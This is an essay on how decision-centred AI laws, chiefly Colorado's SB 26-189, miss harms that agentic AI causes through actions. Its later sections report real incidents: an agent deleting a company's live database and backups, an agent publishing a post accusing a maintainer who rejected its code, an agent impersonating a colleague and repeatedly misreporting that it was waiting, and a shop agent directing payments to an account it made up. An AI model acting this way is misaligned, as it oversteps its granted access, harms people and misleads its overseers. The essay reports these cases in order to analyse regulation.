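# What decision-centred risk frameworks miss about general-purpose and agentic AI

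## Three ways to regulate AI risk: by decision, by operation and by model

Rules on artificial intelligence differ in what triggers them. Many apply only when a company uses software to help make a decision about a person, such as whether to offer them a loan or a job. Others govern how a business operates, whatever tools it uses, and a newer group governs the developers of the most capable AI models. Legislators and regulators wrote these rules at different times to address different harms, so the same piece of software can fall under several of them at one time and none at another.

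A company that rents out apartments in Denver might use one AI agent in its office. The agent reads rental applications and ranks the applicants. It answers tenants' emails about broken boilers, parking and deposit refunds. It also has write access to the payment system, so it can pay contractors and refund deposits without anyone retyping the figures.

The ranking is the easy case because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a statute on automated decisions, covers residential leases, and a ranking that affects who gets the apartment counts as influencing the decision. The company will have to tell applicants about the software and explain a refusal. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), those duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge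 by the AI developer x.AI delays them.

The statute does not cover most of the emails, because it excludes routine customer-service triage and the communication of decisions. It might, however, apply to a reply that turned down a lease renewal.

The agent might also pay the same roofing invoice eleven times, or send a contractor's fee to a fraudster who has emailed "new bank details". The company would lose money, but the statute would impose no duty, because neither error is a decision about a tenant's access to housing. Contract law and the law of fraud would still apply, as they would if a clerk had made the mistake. A bank would also have to answer to its supervisor for the failure of its controls, but the property company has no such supervisor. The developer of the underlying model may have commitments under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models or duties under California's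 SB 53, but both deal with catastrophes far larger than these losses.

### Decisions, actions and agents

A decision is a choice about a particular person or case, such as whether to accept an application, what rent to charge or where to rank someone on a list. A consequential decision affects a person's access to something important, such as work, housing, credit or health care. Colorado and California use the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for software whose output is used in decisions about individuals. A decision-centred rule imposes duties only when somebody uses an AI system's output to make or influence a decision.

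An action is a step by which an agent changes something in the world, such as sending a message, moving money or deleting a file. Actions and decisions overlap. Emailing a refusal, for example, is an action that carries out a decision, and Colorado's definition of a consequential decision includes actions that bear on a person's access to housing or another listed subject. The hard cases are actions that don't carry out such a decision, like the eleventh payment to the roofer.

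"AI agent" has no settled meaning. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, use it for systems that can act independently to pursue complex goals under limited human oversight. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, drew working criteria from earlier definitions instead of adding their own. To enter their index of 30 widely available agents, a system had to operate with little supervision, break a high-level goal into steps, change its surroundings through tools, and handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls without help and have write access to a computer. The property company's agent would probably qualify, but a chatbot that only drafted replies for the staff to send would not.

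Write access matters because it changes how AI can cause harm. A chatbot often does damage only when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it has written. An agent can do the damage directly, as Staufer and colleagues point out. A decision-centred rule suits chatbots fairly well because legislators can impose duties on the person who acts on the output, but with an agent there may be no such person.

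The runaway roofing bill is plausible. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set Claude to run a small vending business in its own office, where it sold metal cubes below cost. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the trouble in the office trial built up over a month of small commercial steps rather than coming from any single wrong output or biased prediction. The sums were trivial and Anthropic had set up the business as an experiment, but companies were already trying agents on real work by mid-2025. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from that time, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

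### Models, and two kinds of risk

Most agents run on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The EU's AI Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the developer brings it to market. The definition, which Germany's network regulator (the Bundesnetzagentur) reproduces in *General-purpose AI models*, excludes models still in research or prototyping.

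Several companies can therefore be involved in building and using one agent. The developer (in EU law, the provider) builds a model or system, and the deployer uses it in its own business. In the Denver case, one firm may have trained the model and another may have turned it into an assistant for landlords, while the property company is the deployer. Much of product-safety law depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for its system. This is easy to state for a tenant-screening tool, but it is unclear what the statement should contain for a model that will also write poems and debug code.

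An emergent capability is an ability that developers did not specifically train for or predict, and that shows up in testing or use. An example would be the Denver agent turning out to be good at finding security holes in the bank's website. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. It also described the way models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*). Abilities can also come from combining agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that a group of simple agents can show a high degree of agency purely through their interactions, but only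 if somebody designs the conditions for it.

Banking has two older terms, "model" and "model risk", and the first can be confusing in discussions of AI. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as how many borrowers will default. Model risk is the potential for adverse financial consequences from such a method, including from decisions that rely on its output. The 2011 guidance, which this one replaced, tied model risk more closely to decisions, attributing the danger to "decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs and reports". A general-purpose model that answers emails is a different kind of system, and the banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the 2026 guidance.

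Operational risk is a broader category, and its definition doesn't mention decisions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Operational risk* (2026) defines it as the risk of losses that stem from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from external events. The Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. Eleven payments for one roof would fit the definition whether a clerk or a language model made them.

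### What each family of rules is for

Decision-centred rules apply when a system's output feeds a decision about a person or, in a bank, about money. The deployer carries most of the duties because it makes the decision and knows whom it affects, while the developer mainly has to supply documentation. Legislators wrote the consumer versions to protect people who are denied something important because of a biased or mistaken score and never learn why. Bank guidance on model risk is also decision-centred, despite its name, but it is meant to protect the bank itself from losses caused by relying on a bad number.

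Operational rules apply largely regardless of who or what made a decision. They require a regulated firm to keep its processes under control. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects a bank's board to approve and periodically review the framework for managing operational risks. Business units manage their own risks, a separate risk function challenges them, and an independent reviewer such as internal audit checks the work of both. Supervisors wrote these rules to prevent losses and keep critical services running through a disruption. The rules cover only the regulated sector, so a landlord who hands payments to the same AI agent as a bank, using the same payment software, has none of the bank's duties.

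Frontier-model frameworks apply to a model before anyone has put it to a particular use. They are laws, codes or company policies that require developers of the most capable models to assess and limit severe risks. Whether a model is covered usually depends on how capable it is or how much computing power was used to train it. The European Commission describes the "systemic risks" of such models as risks of large-scale harm, and the EU code singles out weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025. They found that most risk-management efforts were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were starting to turn them into law. A developer could comply fully with such a framework without being able to help the Denver company with its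 duplicate invoices.

### Why the decision became the usual trigger

Regulation by decision partly reflects what AI software used to do. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, observe that the earlier generation of regulated AI was predictive. Developers trained each system for one task, such as scoring a borrower or screening a tenant, and the systems all served as tools for decision-making. Across industries, people complained that the systems were unfair and opaque and that nobody could be held responsible. Policymakers could therefore draw up one set of protections, including notice, explanation and a ban on discrimination, and expect it to suit hiring about as well as housing. When Senator Ron Wyden and two colleagues introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2022, their announcement referred to "critical decisions" about health,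 finances, housing and education.

Decisions are also convenient to write laws about. A decision affects a particular person, who can be notified, and happens at a particular time, from which deadlines can run. Whoever made it ought to have a reason, which the affected person can ask for before appealing the result. The duties that the Colorado General Assembly enacted closely match these features: notice beforehand, a plain-language account within thirty days of an adverse outcome, a way to correct wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable.

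The same safeguards are hard to apply to the roofing payments. It is unclear who should get the notice, since the tenants have no direct stake and the roofer is happy with the payments. It is also unclear how many decisions there were. There may have been eleven, or perhaps only one, on the Monday when the agent misread an email and filed the invoice as unpaid. The reason for the payments is spread across a chain of steps. An appeal would not help, because the company wants to get its money back and stop the agent.

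Decisions are also easier to test. A developer of a predictive tool can run it on held-back records with known outcomes, count the errors and check whether they fall more heavily on one group than another. Wang and Barocas explain that audits and impact assessments developed around this kind of testing, which becomes less feasible when a system has no specific task to measure. Even an agent that does make decisions can be hard to test this way. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, equity and local priorities conflict and no single allocation is plainly correct.

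Legislators have continued to regulate AI by decision as agents have spread. In 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, Colorado replaced a law on "high-risk" AI systems with one on the use of automated technology in consequential decisions. A reasonable argument for this approach is that rules covering general-purpose models as such have little to go by except technical properties like size and computing power. Wang and Barocas call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" and would regulate uses and impacts instead. Their argument only partly supports regulating by decision, however, because "use" is a wider category than "decision". Their own examples include coding assistance that introduces security flaws and legal drafting that leaks a client's secrets, neither of which needs to involve a decision about anyone's access to anything.

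### The question

Few people dispute that decision-centred rules are useful. An applicant ranked last of nine, for example, has a good claim to know that software did the ranking and to have a human review it. People disagree about whether such rules are enough on their own.

One can argue that decision-centred rules are enough because nearly all the harms that justify a special AI law occur through decisions. A stronger argument concedes that many do not, but holds that other law already deals with them. Wang and Barocas describe a camp that regards generative AI as a "normal technology" and would rather strengthen existing sector rules than invent new ones. On this view, the Denver company needs no AI statute for its payments, because contract, fraud and negligence law apply whether a person or software makes them. Automated decisions got their own statute because, unusually, the people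 they harmed could not see how the harm came about. If this is right, decision-centred rules are not enough on their own, but the law as a whole may be, and new regulation would mostly add paperwork.

Much of the general law that applies to AI works through lawsuits after harm has occurred. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) shows how lawmakers in the United States and Europe turned instead to risk regulation, which tries to find and reduce dangers in advance. Kaminski points out that such regulation copes badly with harms that are hard to measure and typically does not compensate the injured. Still, the difference in timing matters because, for an agent with write access, it is much harder to show that somebody had a duty to prevent a harm than to show that some law applies to it.

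A coverage gap is a harm, an actor or a stage of use to which no duty in a given framework applies. Every framework has gaps, usually on purpose, and a gap in one is harmless if another framework covers it. The Denver payments fall into a gap in Colorado's decision statute, but they reveal a gap in the law as a whole only if no other law required anyone to act before the eleventh invoice went out.

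## How a decision law determines what it covers

Colorado's statute, SB 26-189, applies to some of the Denver agent's work and not to the rest. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly set its scope through a series of nested definitions, which amount to five tests:

1. The technology processes personal data and generates output, such as a score or a recommendation.
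2. Somebody uses the output to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.
3. The output "materially influences" the result.
4. The decision concerns one of seven covered domains: education, employment, residential leases and purchases, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.
5. No exclusion applies.

A use of software has to pass all five before anyone owes anything under the statute.

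### Personal data, individuals and influence

Almost any office agent meets the first test, because it routinely handles names, addresses and bank details. The test applies to the technology as a whole rather than to each task, so it doesn't distinguish ranking applicants from paying a roofer.

The second test is narrower because the output has to concern an individual, which rules out a roofing company but not necessarily a self-employed roofer. But the law's verbs are broad. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that a tool that only guides or assists a decision can count, even if a person makes the decision.

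The third test has caused the most argument. Under the statute, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal ("non-de minimis") factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The attorney general may write rules to clarify this. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two standards for comment. Under Standard 1, a factor is minimal only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, a factor is minimal if it was not substantial, and one sign of this is that other, independent information played a significantly larger role.

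Suppose the agent ranks nine applicants, and the leasing manager then reads all nine files and picks the top-ranked applicant. Under Standard 1, the ranking very probably counts, unless she wrote down her own choice before seeing it. Under Standard 2, the company could argue that the files mattered much more, provided she understood them and had the authority to choose someone else. Both standards presume that the output mattered if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker saw it and the result matched it, so the company has to show that it did not.

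The Department adopted Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw welcomes the choice but argues that a match between the system's output and the final decision should not trigger the presumption, because this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the system still triggers it. That is true, but an applicant can't see how the reviewer decided, whereas the company can keep a record. A presumption that the company can rebut therefore seems reasonable.

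This matters little when an agent ranks the applicants, picks one and sends the refusals itself, because there is no human judgement to weigh against the output. The Department's August draft includes several examples in which an automated system is the "sole basis" for a decision, and all of them count. Replacing the manager with an agent therefore makes the third test easier to meet.

### The domain and the word "action"

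The statute defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer that relates to one of the seven domains. If the agent wrongly concludes that a tenant's lease ended in June and switches off her electronic key, the statute would probably apply. Nobody at the company decided to exclude her, but the agent has taken an action that affects her access to a rented home.

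The word "action" has less effect than it might because the definition of automated decision-making technology omits it. Under that definition, the output has to feed into a "decision, judgment, or determination". An agent that locks out a tenant because it misjudged her lease has made a determination about her, but one that locks her out by entering the wrong number while cancelling a lost key has not. In the second case, the company could argue that the statute doesn't apply. Colorado's separate ban on landlord lockouts would help her in both cases, and sooner than an explanation due within thirty days.

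The statute doesn't cover the roofing payments, even on the broadest reading of "action", because they don't affect any consumer's access to a lease, a job or a loan. That would still be true if legislators deleted "decision" and kept only "action". What the statute covers depends on who is affected and in which domain, as well as on the word "decision".

Most of the agent's tasks are fairly easy to place:

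| Task | Does the statute apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking rental applicants | Yes | The ranking affects who gets a lease |
| Deciding whether to renew a lease | Yes | Renewal determines access to housing |
| Setting each tenant's deposit | Probably | The August draft treats a higher deposit as an adverse outcome |
| Shortlisting applicants for a caretaker's job | Yes | Employment is a covered domain |
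| Emailing a refusal that a manager decided on alone | No | The statute excludes the communication of decisions |
| Booking the boiler engineer | No | The statute excludes routine scheduling |
| Choosing among three roofers' bids | No | The employment domain requires an employer-employee relationship |
| Paying one roofing invoice eleven times | No | No consumer's access to a covered domain is at stake |
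| Sending a contractor's fee to a fraudster | No | No consumer's access to a covered domain is at stake |

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defined a financial or lending service to include "installment payment plans". Under that definition, an agent that sent a two-line email refusing a tenant's request to pay March's rent in three instalments might have made a consequential decision, even though a landlord who agrees to such a request doesn't look like a provider of financial services.

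The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to this kind of breadth in its *Colorado ADMT Comments* (2026), submitted before the August draft, warning that the act could be read to cover "a very broad range of ordinary business activity". The act could be that broad and still cover too little, because it could apply to a refused payment plan but not to eleven payments for one roof.

### Exclusions that matter for general-purpose AI

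The statute excludes technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to answer questions, make recommendations or generate other content. The exclusion applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the system for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy forbids that use.

A general chatbot with such a policy stays outside the statute when it explains to a tenant how deposits work. If a landlord configures the same chatbot to screen applicants, it no longer meets the first condition, because the statute refers to configuration "by a person", not only by the developer. A developer therefore can't exempt its customers from the statute by writing a policy that they ignore.

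CCIA's *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from a technology trade association, makes the opposite objection. It argues that any one of the listed verbs is enough to defeat the exclusion, and that this leaves providers of general-purpose chat systems uncertain when customers use those systems for consequential decisions on their own initiative. The worry is reasonable, but the providers' exposure looks small. Their documentation duties apply only where the system was marketed, configured, licensed or otherwise supplied for such decisions, and the statute exempts a developer if an unaffiliated company has modified the system and changed its intended use.

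A neighbouring exclusion covers tools that people use "solely" to summarise, draft or route information for human review. The chat exclusion doesn't contain that word, so it is unclear whether a system loses it by also issuing refunds and cancelling keys.

The statute also excludes activities relating to technologies for cybersecurity, system reliability and fraud prevention. Suppose the Denver agent rejects an applicant because it judges her payslips to be forged. She has been refused housing, but the company could call this fraud prevention and give her neither an explanation nor a review. The fraud clause ends with a reference to controls "required under state or federal law", and it is unclear whether that phrase limits the whole exclusion. There is a good reason for a fraud exclusion, since telling a forger which detail gave the payslip away would help with the next attempt. But an honest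 applicant whose payslip looks odd could also be left without an explanation or a review.

The last of these exclusions covers companies that build AI for their own use. A company is not a "developer" if it makes a system and uses it internally without offering it to others for consequential decisions. An AI company that runs an unreleased model on its own servers therefore doesn't have to supply documentation. If it used the model to screen its own job applicants, it would still be a deployer and would have to notify them. If the model only writes code or takes security tests inside the company, the statute imposes no duties, and it would impose none even without this exclusion, because no consumer is involved.

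Colorado's rulemaking has not specified how the law applies to AI agents. The attorney general used the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) to ask the public about definitions in June, and the department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) to explain the draft rules in August. Neither document mentions AI agents, and neither do the August notice or the August draft's rules on automated decisions.

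Two passages come close. The Colorado Department of Law gives the example of a company that builds an application on another developer's large language model and sells it to businesses. If the application is sold for consequential decisions, the company must pass on any documentation the model's developer created under the statute, "to the extent possible". A model developer that never offered its model for such decisions may have created none. The department also asked who should have the deployer's duties when a vendor runs the system, as when a staffing agency scores applicants for an employer. The same question arises if the Denver company rents its agent from a software firm.

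### What an applicant gets

The company must first tell people that it uses, or will use, covered software in decisions that affect them. A prominent public notice, such as a link on an apartment application page, is enough.

If the decision goes against an applicant, the company has thirty days to describe the decision and the software's role in it in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, its developer and the sources of the personal data. The August draft would require specific reasons, such as a credit score or length of employment, and would not accept "internal standards or policies". A company that couldn't explain how the system influenced the decision would be in breach.

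That last requirement is hard to meet for a landlord who ranks applicants with a language model. The model will readily generate a reason for ranking someone ninth, but that reason may not be what produced the ranking. A cautious landlord would probably have the model score applicants against a short list of fixed criteria, which would be an improvement whatever the technology.

The applicant can then ask for the data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected. The right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant can have a false eviction record corrected but can't demand a higher rank. But under the August draft, the company would have to rerun the decision with the corrected data if the applicant asked for reconsideration.

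Finally, the applicant can ask for a human review of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the result, and have access to the relevant evidence and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must not simply default to that output. The August draft would add that the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. It would also bar the use of automated decision-making technology in the review and give the company 45 days to finish. If the refusal severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need, the company would have to review it unless it could prove that a review was impossible or could not change the result.

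The Colorado Department of Law works through two cases in which a property manager refuses to renew a lease. In the first, the system counted violations of the rental agreement without knowing that an investigation had cleared the tenant. The reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence, because checking the software would not supply the missing information. In the second, the tenant has a clean record and all the data is correct, which suggests that the system malfunctioned. The reviewer then has to investigate the system, and if the company can't fix it, a person must consider the tenant's evidence afresh. A small landlord can't examine the inner workings of a general-purpose model, so a case like this would probably end with a person reading the file and deciding, which is a good result for the tenant.

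A reviewer can spend days on one refusal and one file, but a person overseeing an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour can't give each step that much time.

Enforcement may be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties and consumer rights, and the statute creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, a company generally gets sixty days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, but knowing or repeat offenders can lose that chance. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the Department of Law would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw quotes the Department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust.

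### Why Colorado narrowed its 2024 act

SB 26-189 replaced SB 24-205, which never took effect. The earlier law was the first comprehensive state AI statute in the United States and was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Polis signed it in 2024 while objecting to its "complex compliance regime", and soon set up a working group to revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine describes heavy pressure from industry, then a federal suit by x.AI to stop enforcement. The attorney general joined x.AI in asking the court for a pause, and the court's order also covered any replacement passed in the same session. Both houses then passed SB 26-189 by an overwhelming majority.

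Colorado's legislators removed most of the duties that would have applied before anyone was harmed. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act, publishes draft rules* lists mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the duties removed. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change more favourably, as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

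That description is only partly right, because the trigger moved very little. The old act already defined "high-risk" systems as those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. The timing changed more. The old act would have required larger landlords to assess a ranking system before using it, whereas their main task under the new one is to explain results to people they have already turned down.

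Losing the old duties matters less for AI agents than it sounds, because those duties concerned discrimination. They would not have made anyone consider what happens when an agent pays an invoice twice. An assessment might have led a company to examine the whole system, including its access to the bank account, but the act did not require this.

The new statute is still useful. It applies equally to a points table and a language model, so legislators don't need to amend it when landlords change software. It makes the deployer answerable to the applicant even when the developer owes nothing. It also leaves discrimination law in force and voids contract terms that would shift a company's own liability for discriminatory decisions onto its supplier or customer. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as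 the deadline for the required rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules in written comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, and its counsel also testified at the October hearing.

### California and the GDPR

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's statute, but cover fewer companies and fewer systems. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act, meaning those with annual revenue of at least roughly $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado sets no such minimum size and includes nonprofits. A landlord with forty apartments could easily be covered by Colorado's rules but not by California's.

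California's test for human involvement also makes it much easier for a company to avoid the regulations. They cover software only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. Software falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The regulations would cover the ranking if a Sacramento leasing manager just clicked "accept", but not if the manager read the files properly. Colorado's Standard 2 relies on similar facts about the reviewer's knowledge, work and authority, so the October draft moved the two states' rules closer together.

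California's regulations, when they apply, give people more rights than Colorado's SB 26-189. With some exceptions, the business must offer either a way to opt out of the automated process or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. SB 26-189 has no opt-out. Colorado's separate privacy act lets people opt out of some automated profiling, including in housing decisions, but companies may refuse the request if a human was sufficiently involved. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that SB 26-189 doesn't explain how its rights fit with those in the privacy act.

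Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, partly to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

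The word "solely" makes Article 22 narrower than Colorado's statute, but courts have not let companies avoid it by adding a token human. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision when lenders drew strongly on it. Article 22 is broader than either American law in one respect, because it has no list of domains, whereas the EU's AI Act has one for its high-risk systems. The GDPR's preamble states that a decision "may include a measure", so whether Article 22 covered the tenant's cancelled key would depend on how seriously the cancellation affected her.

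Eleven payments to a roofing company would still fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, since no individual suffers a significant effect. But most of the GDPR's other provisions apply to any processing of personal data, whether or not it leads to a decision. If an agent in Dublin attached one applicant's bank statements to an email meant for another, the landlord could have breached its duty to keep the data secure, even though the agent had decided nothing about either applicant.

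## Harm from actions that are not decisions

Colorado's statute, California's regulations and Article 22 of the GDPR all miss the eleven payments to the Denver roofer. The case suggests a general argument with three premises:

1. AI agents can cause harm through sequences of actions.
2. Often no step in the sequence is a decision about a person of the kind that a decision-centred rule covers.
3. The duties in such a rule begin only when an AI system's output feeds a decision of that kind.

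If all three are true, the duties often never begin for harm that an agent causes, though other law may still apply.

The premise about when duties begin is true by definition, because that is what makes a rule decision-centred. The Denver company already has duties under Colorado's statute because its agent ranks applicants, so someone there will have to learn a little about how the agent works. But those duties concern the ranking, and the company could meet them all without examining the agent's access to the bank account. The other two premises depend on what agents do.

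### How sequences of actions cause harm

Anthropic's shop trials are useful evidence because the company published its own product's failures. *Project Vend* describes the first trial, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in the San Francisco office. The model could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers, change prices and email Andon Labs, the company that helped run the trial and restocked the shelves. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

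The steepest loss came from the underpriced metal cubes, but the agent made many smaller mistakes. Customers talked it into discount codes, and it let others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days. None of these steps was a decision about anyone's access to anything important, and most would have looked like ordinary shopkeeping on their own.

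The second trial went better. In *Project Vend* (2025), its follow-up report, Anthropic says it used newer models and gave the agent a customer database and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by late in the trial. Anthropic credits much of this to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. An AI "chief executive" helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the chief executive shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. The shopkeeper still had to check with a person before buying anything, so the improvement doesn't show how it would have managed with its own access to payments.

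During the second trial, the two agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of a large quantity of onions months ahead. They dropped the plan after an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. This supports the view that existing law already covers many such actions, because the ban applies whether a person or software arranges the contract. But the agents stopped only because the employee happened to know about the ban.

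Anthropic chose to run the shop and paid for its mistakes, but in April 2026 an agent's mistake also hurt people who had not chosen to use it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Crane reported that Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command. The outage lasted thirty hours and also disrupted the company's customers, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

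TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The error should have stayed within a test environment, but the agent's access tokens had permissions broad enough to reach the live system. Railway, the cloud provider, let one command erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) adds that Railway's chief executive later helped restore the data.

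A single command did the damage at PocketOS, so the case is weak evidence about long sequences of actions. It is better evidence that an agent can do serious damage without deciding anything about a person. Sceptics of new AI law can also fairly cite it, since confirmation prompts and separate backups were good practice long before AI agents existed.

### Is every action a decision?

A defender of decision-centred rules could reply that the rules already apply to everything an agent does, because every action involves a choice and a choice is a decision. On this view, an agent that deletes a database has decided to delete it.

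This is partly right, as the case of the tenant locked out over a misread lease shows. Such cases may become more common. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) reports a warning from the UK's data protection regulator that the "rapid automation of tasks" could lead to more automated decision-making. A company that hands an agent a hundred office tasks will probably hand it a few decisions about individuals without noticing.

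But the objection uses "decision" in two senses. The Denver agent did decide to pay the roofer in the ordinary sense of the word, which is much wider than the sense used in decision-centred rules. Legislators know the wider sense too. The EU's AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues quote it, defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", but it attaches most of its duties to a list of high-risk uses instead of to every output.

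If legislators adopted the wider sense of "decision", the duties attached to decisions would become unworkable. A 500-step job would contain 500 decisions, and the company would have to work out whom to notify about each database query and how that person could appeal. A regulator would soon have to exempt nearly all of these decisions, which would bring back something like the narrow definition.

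The argument is harder to make when an agent does single out a person. In February 2026, an agent offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

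Publishing that post was a choice about a particular person, but it did not determine his access to work, credit or housing, so Colorado's statute would not cover it. In Europe, Shambaugh could perhaps argue that the post affected him significantly enough for Article 22. Even then, a right to human review of the decision to publish would help him less than getting the post taken down. Defamation law fits better if the accusations were false, but he would need somebody to sue. The agent's operator came forward only anonymously, in an account that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The operator called the agent a social experiment and had switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the post was published.

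In other cases it is hard to identify any one step as the decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the next 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for Alex's reply. The task failed because of how these steps combined. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and an administrator could have reversed the renaming in a minute.

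The argument therefore holds despite the objection, but in a limited form. Many harmful actions by agents are decisions in the everyday sense, and some are decisions in the legal sense. Many others, including the most expensive ones discussed here, do not meet the legal definition.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to do harm. Suppose that each step is harmless with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* steps are harmless is then *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.999, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 39% over 500 steps and 63% over 1,000. Keeping it below 1% over 500 steps would require a rate of no more than about one harmful step in 50,000.

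In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same mathematics to data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. A model with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted the results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. On this model, an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks can reach 99% reliability only on tasks of less than a minute.

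Ord's data came from agents that are now old, and it recorded whether tasks failed, not whether they did harm. Most failed tasks harm nobody. Ord offers the model as a baseline rather than a law. Human performance in the same data fell more slowly than the model predicts, possibly because people corrected their earlier mistakes.

The weakest assumption is independence. If one step in a thousand is harmful, a 500-step run contains half a harmful step on average, however the errors are related. Correlation changes how they are spread across runs:

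| How harmful steps are spread | Chance that a 500-step run contains any | Average number in a run that does |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one in a run | 50% | 1 |
| Independently | 39% | 1.3 |
| In bursts of 50 | 1% | 50 |
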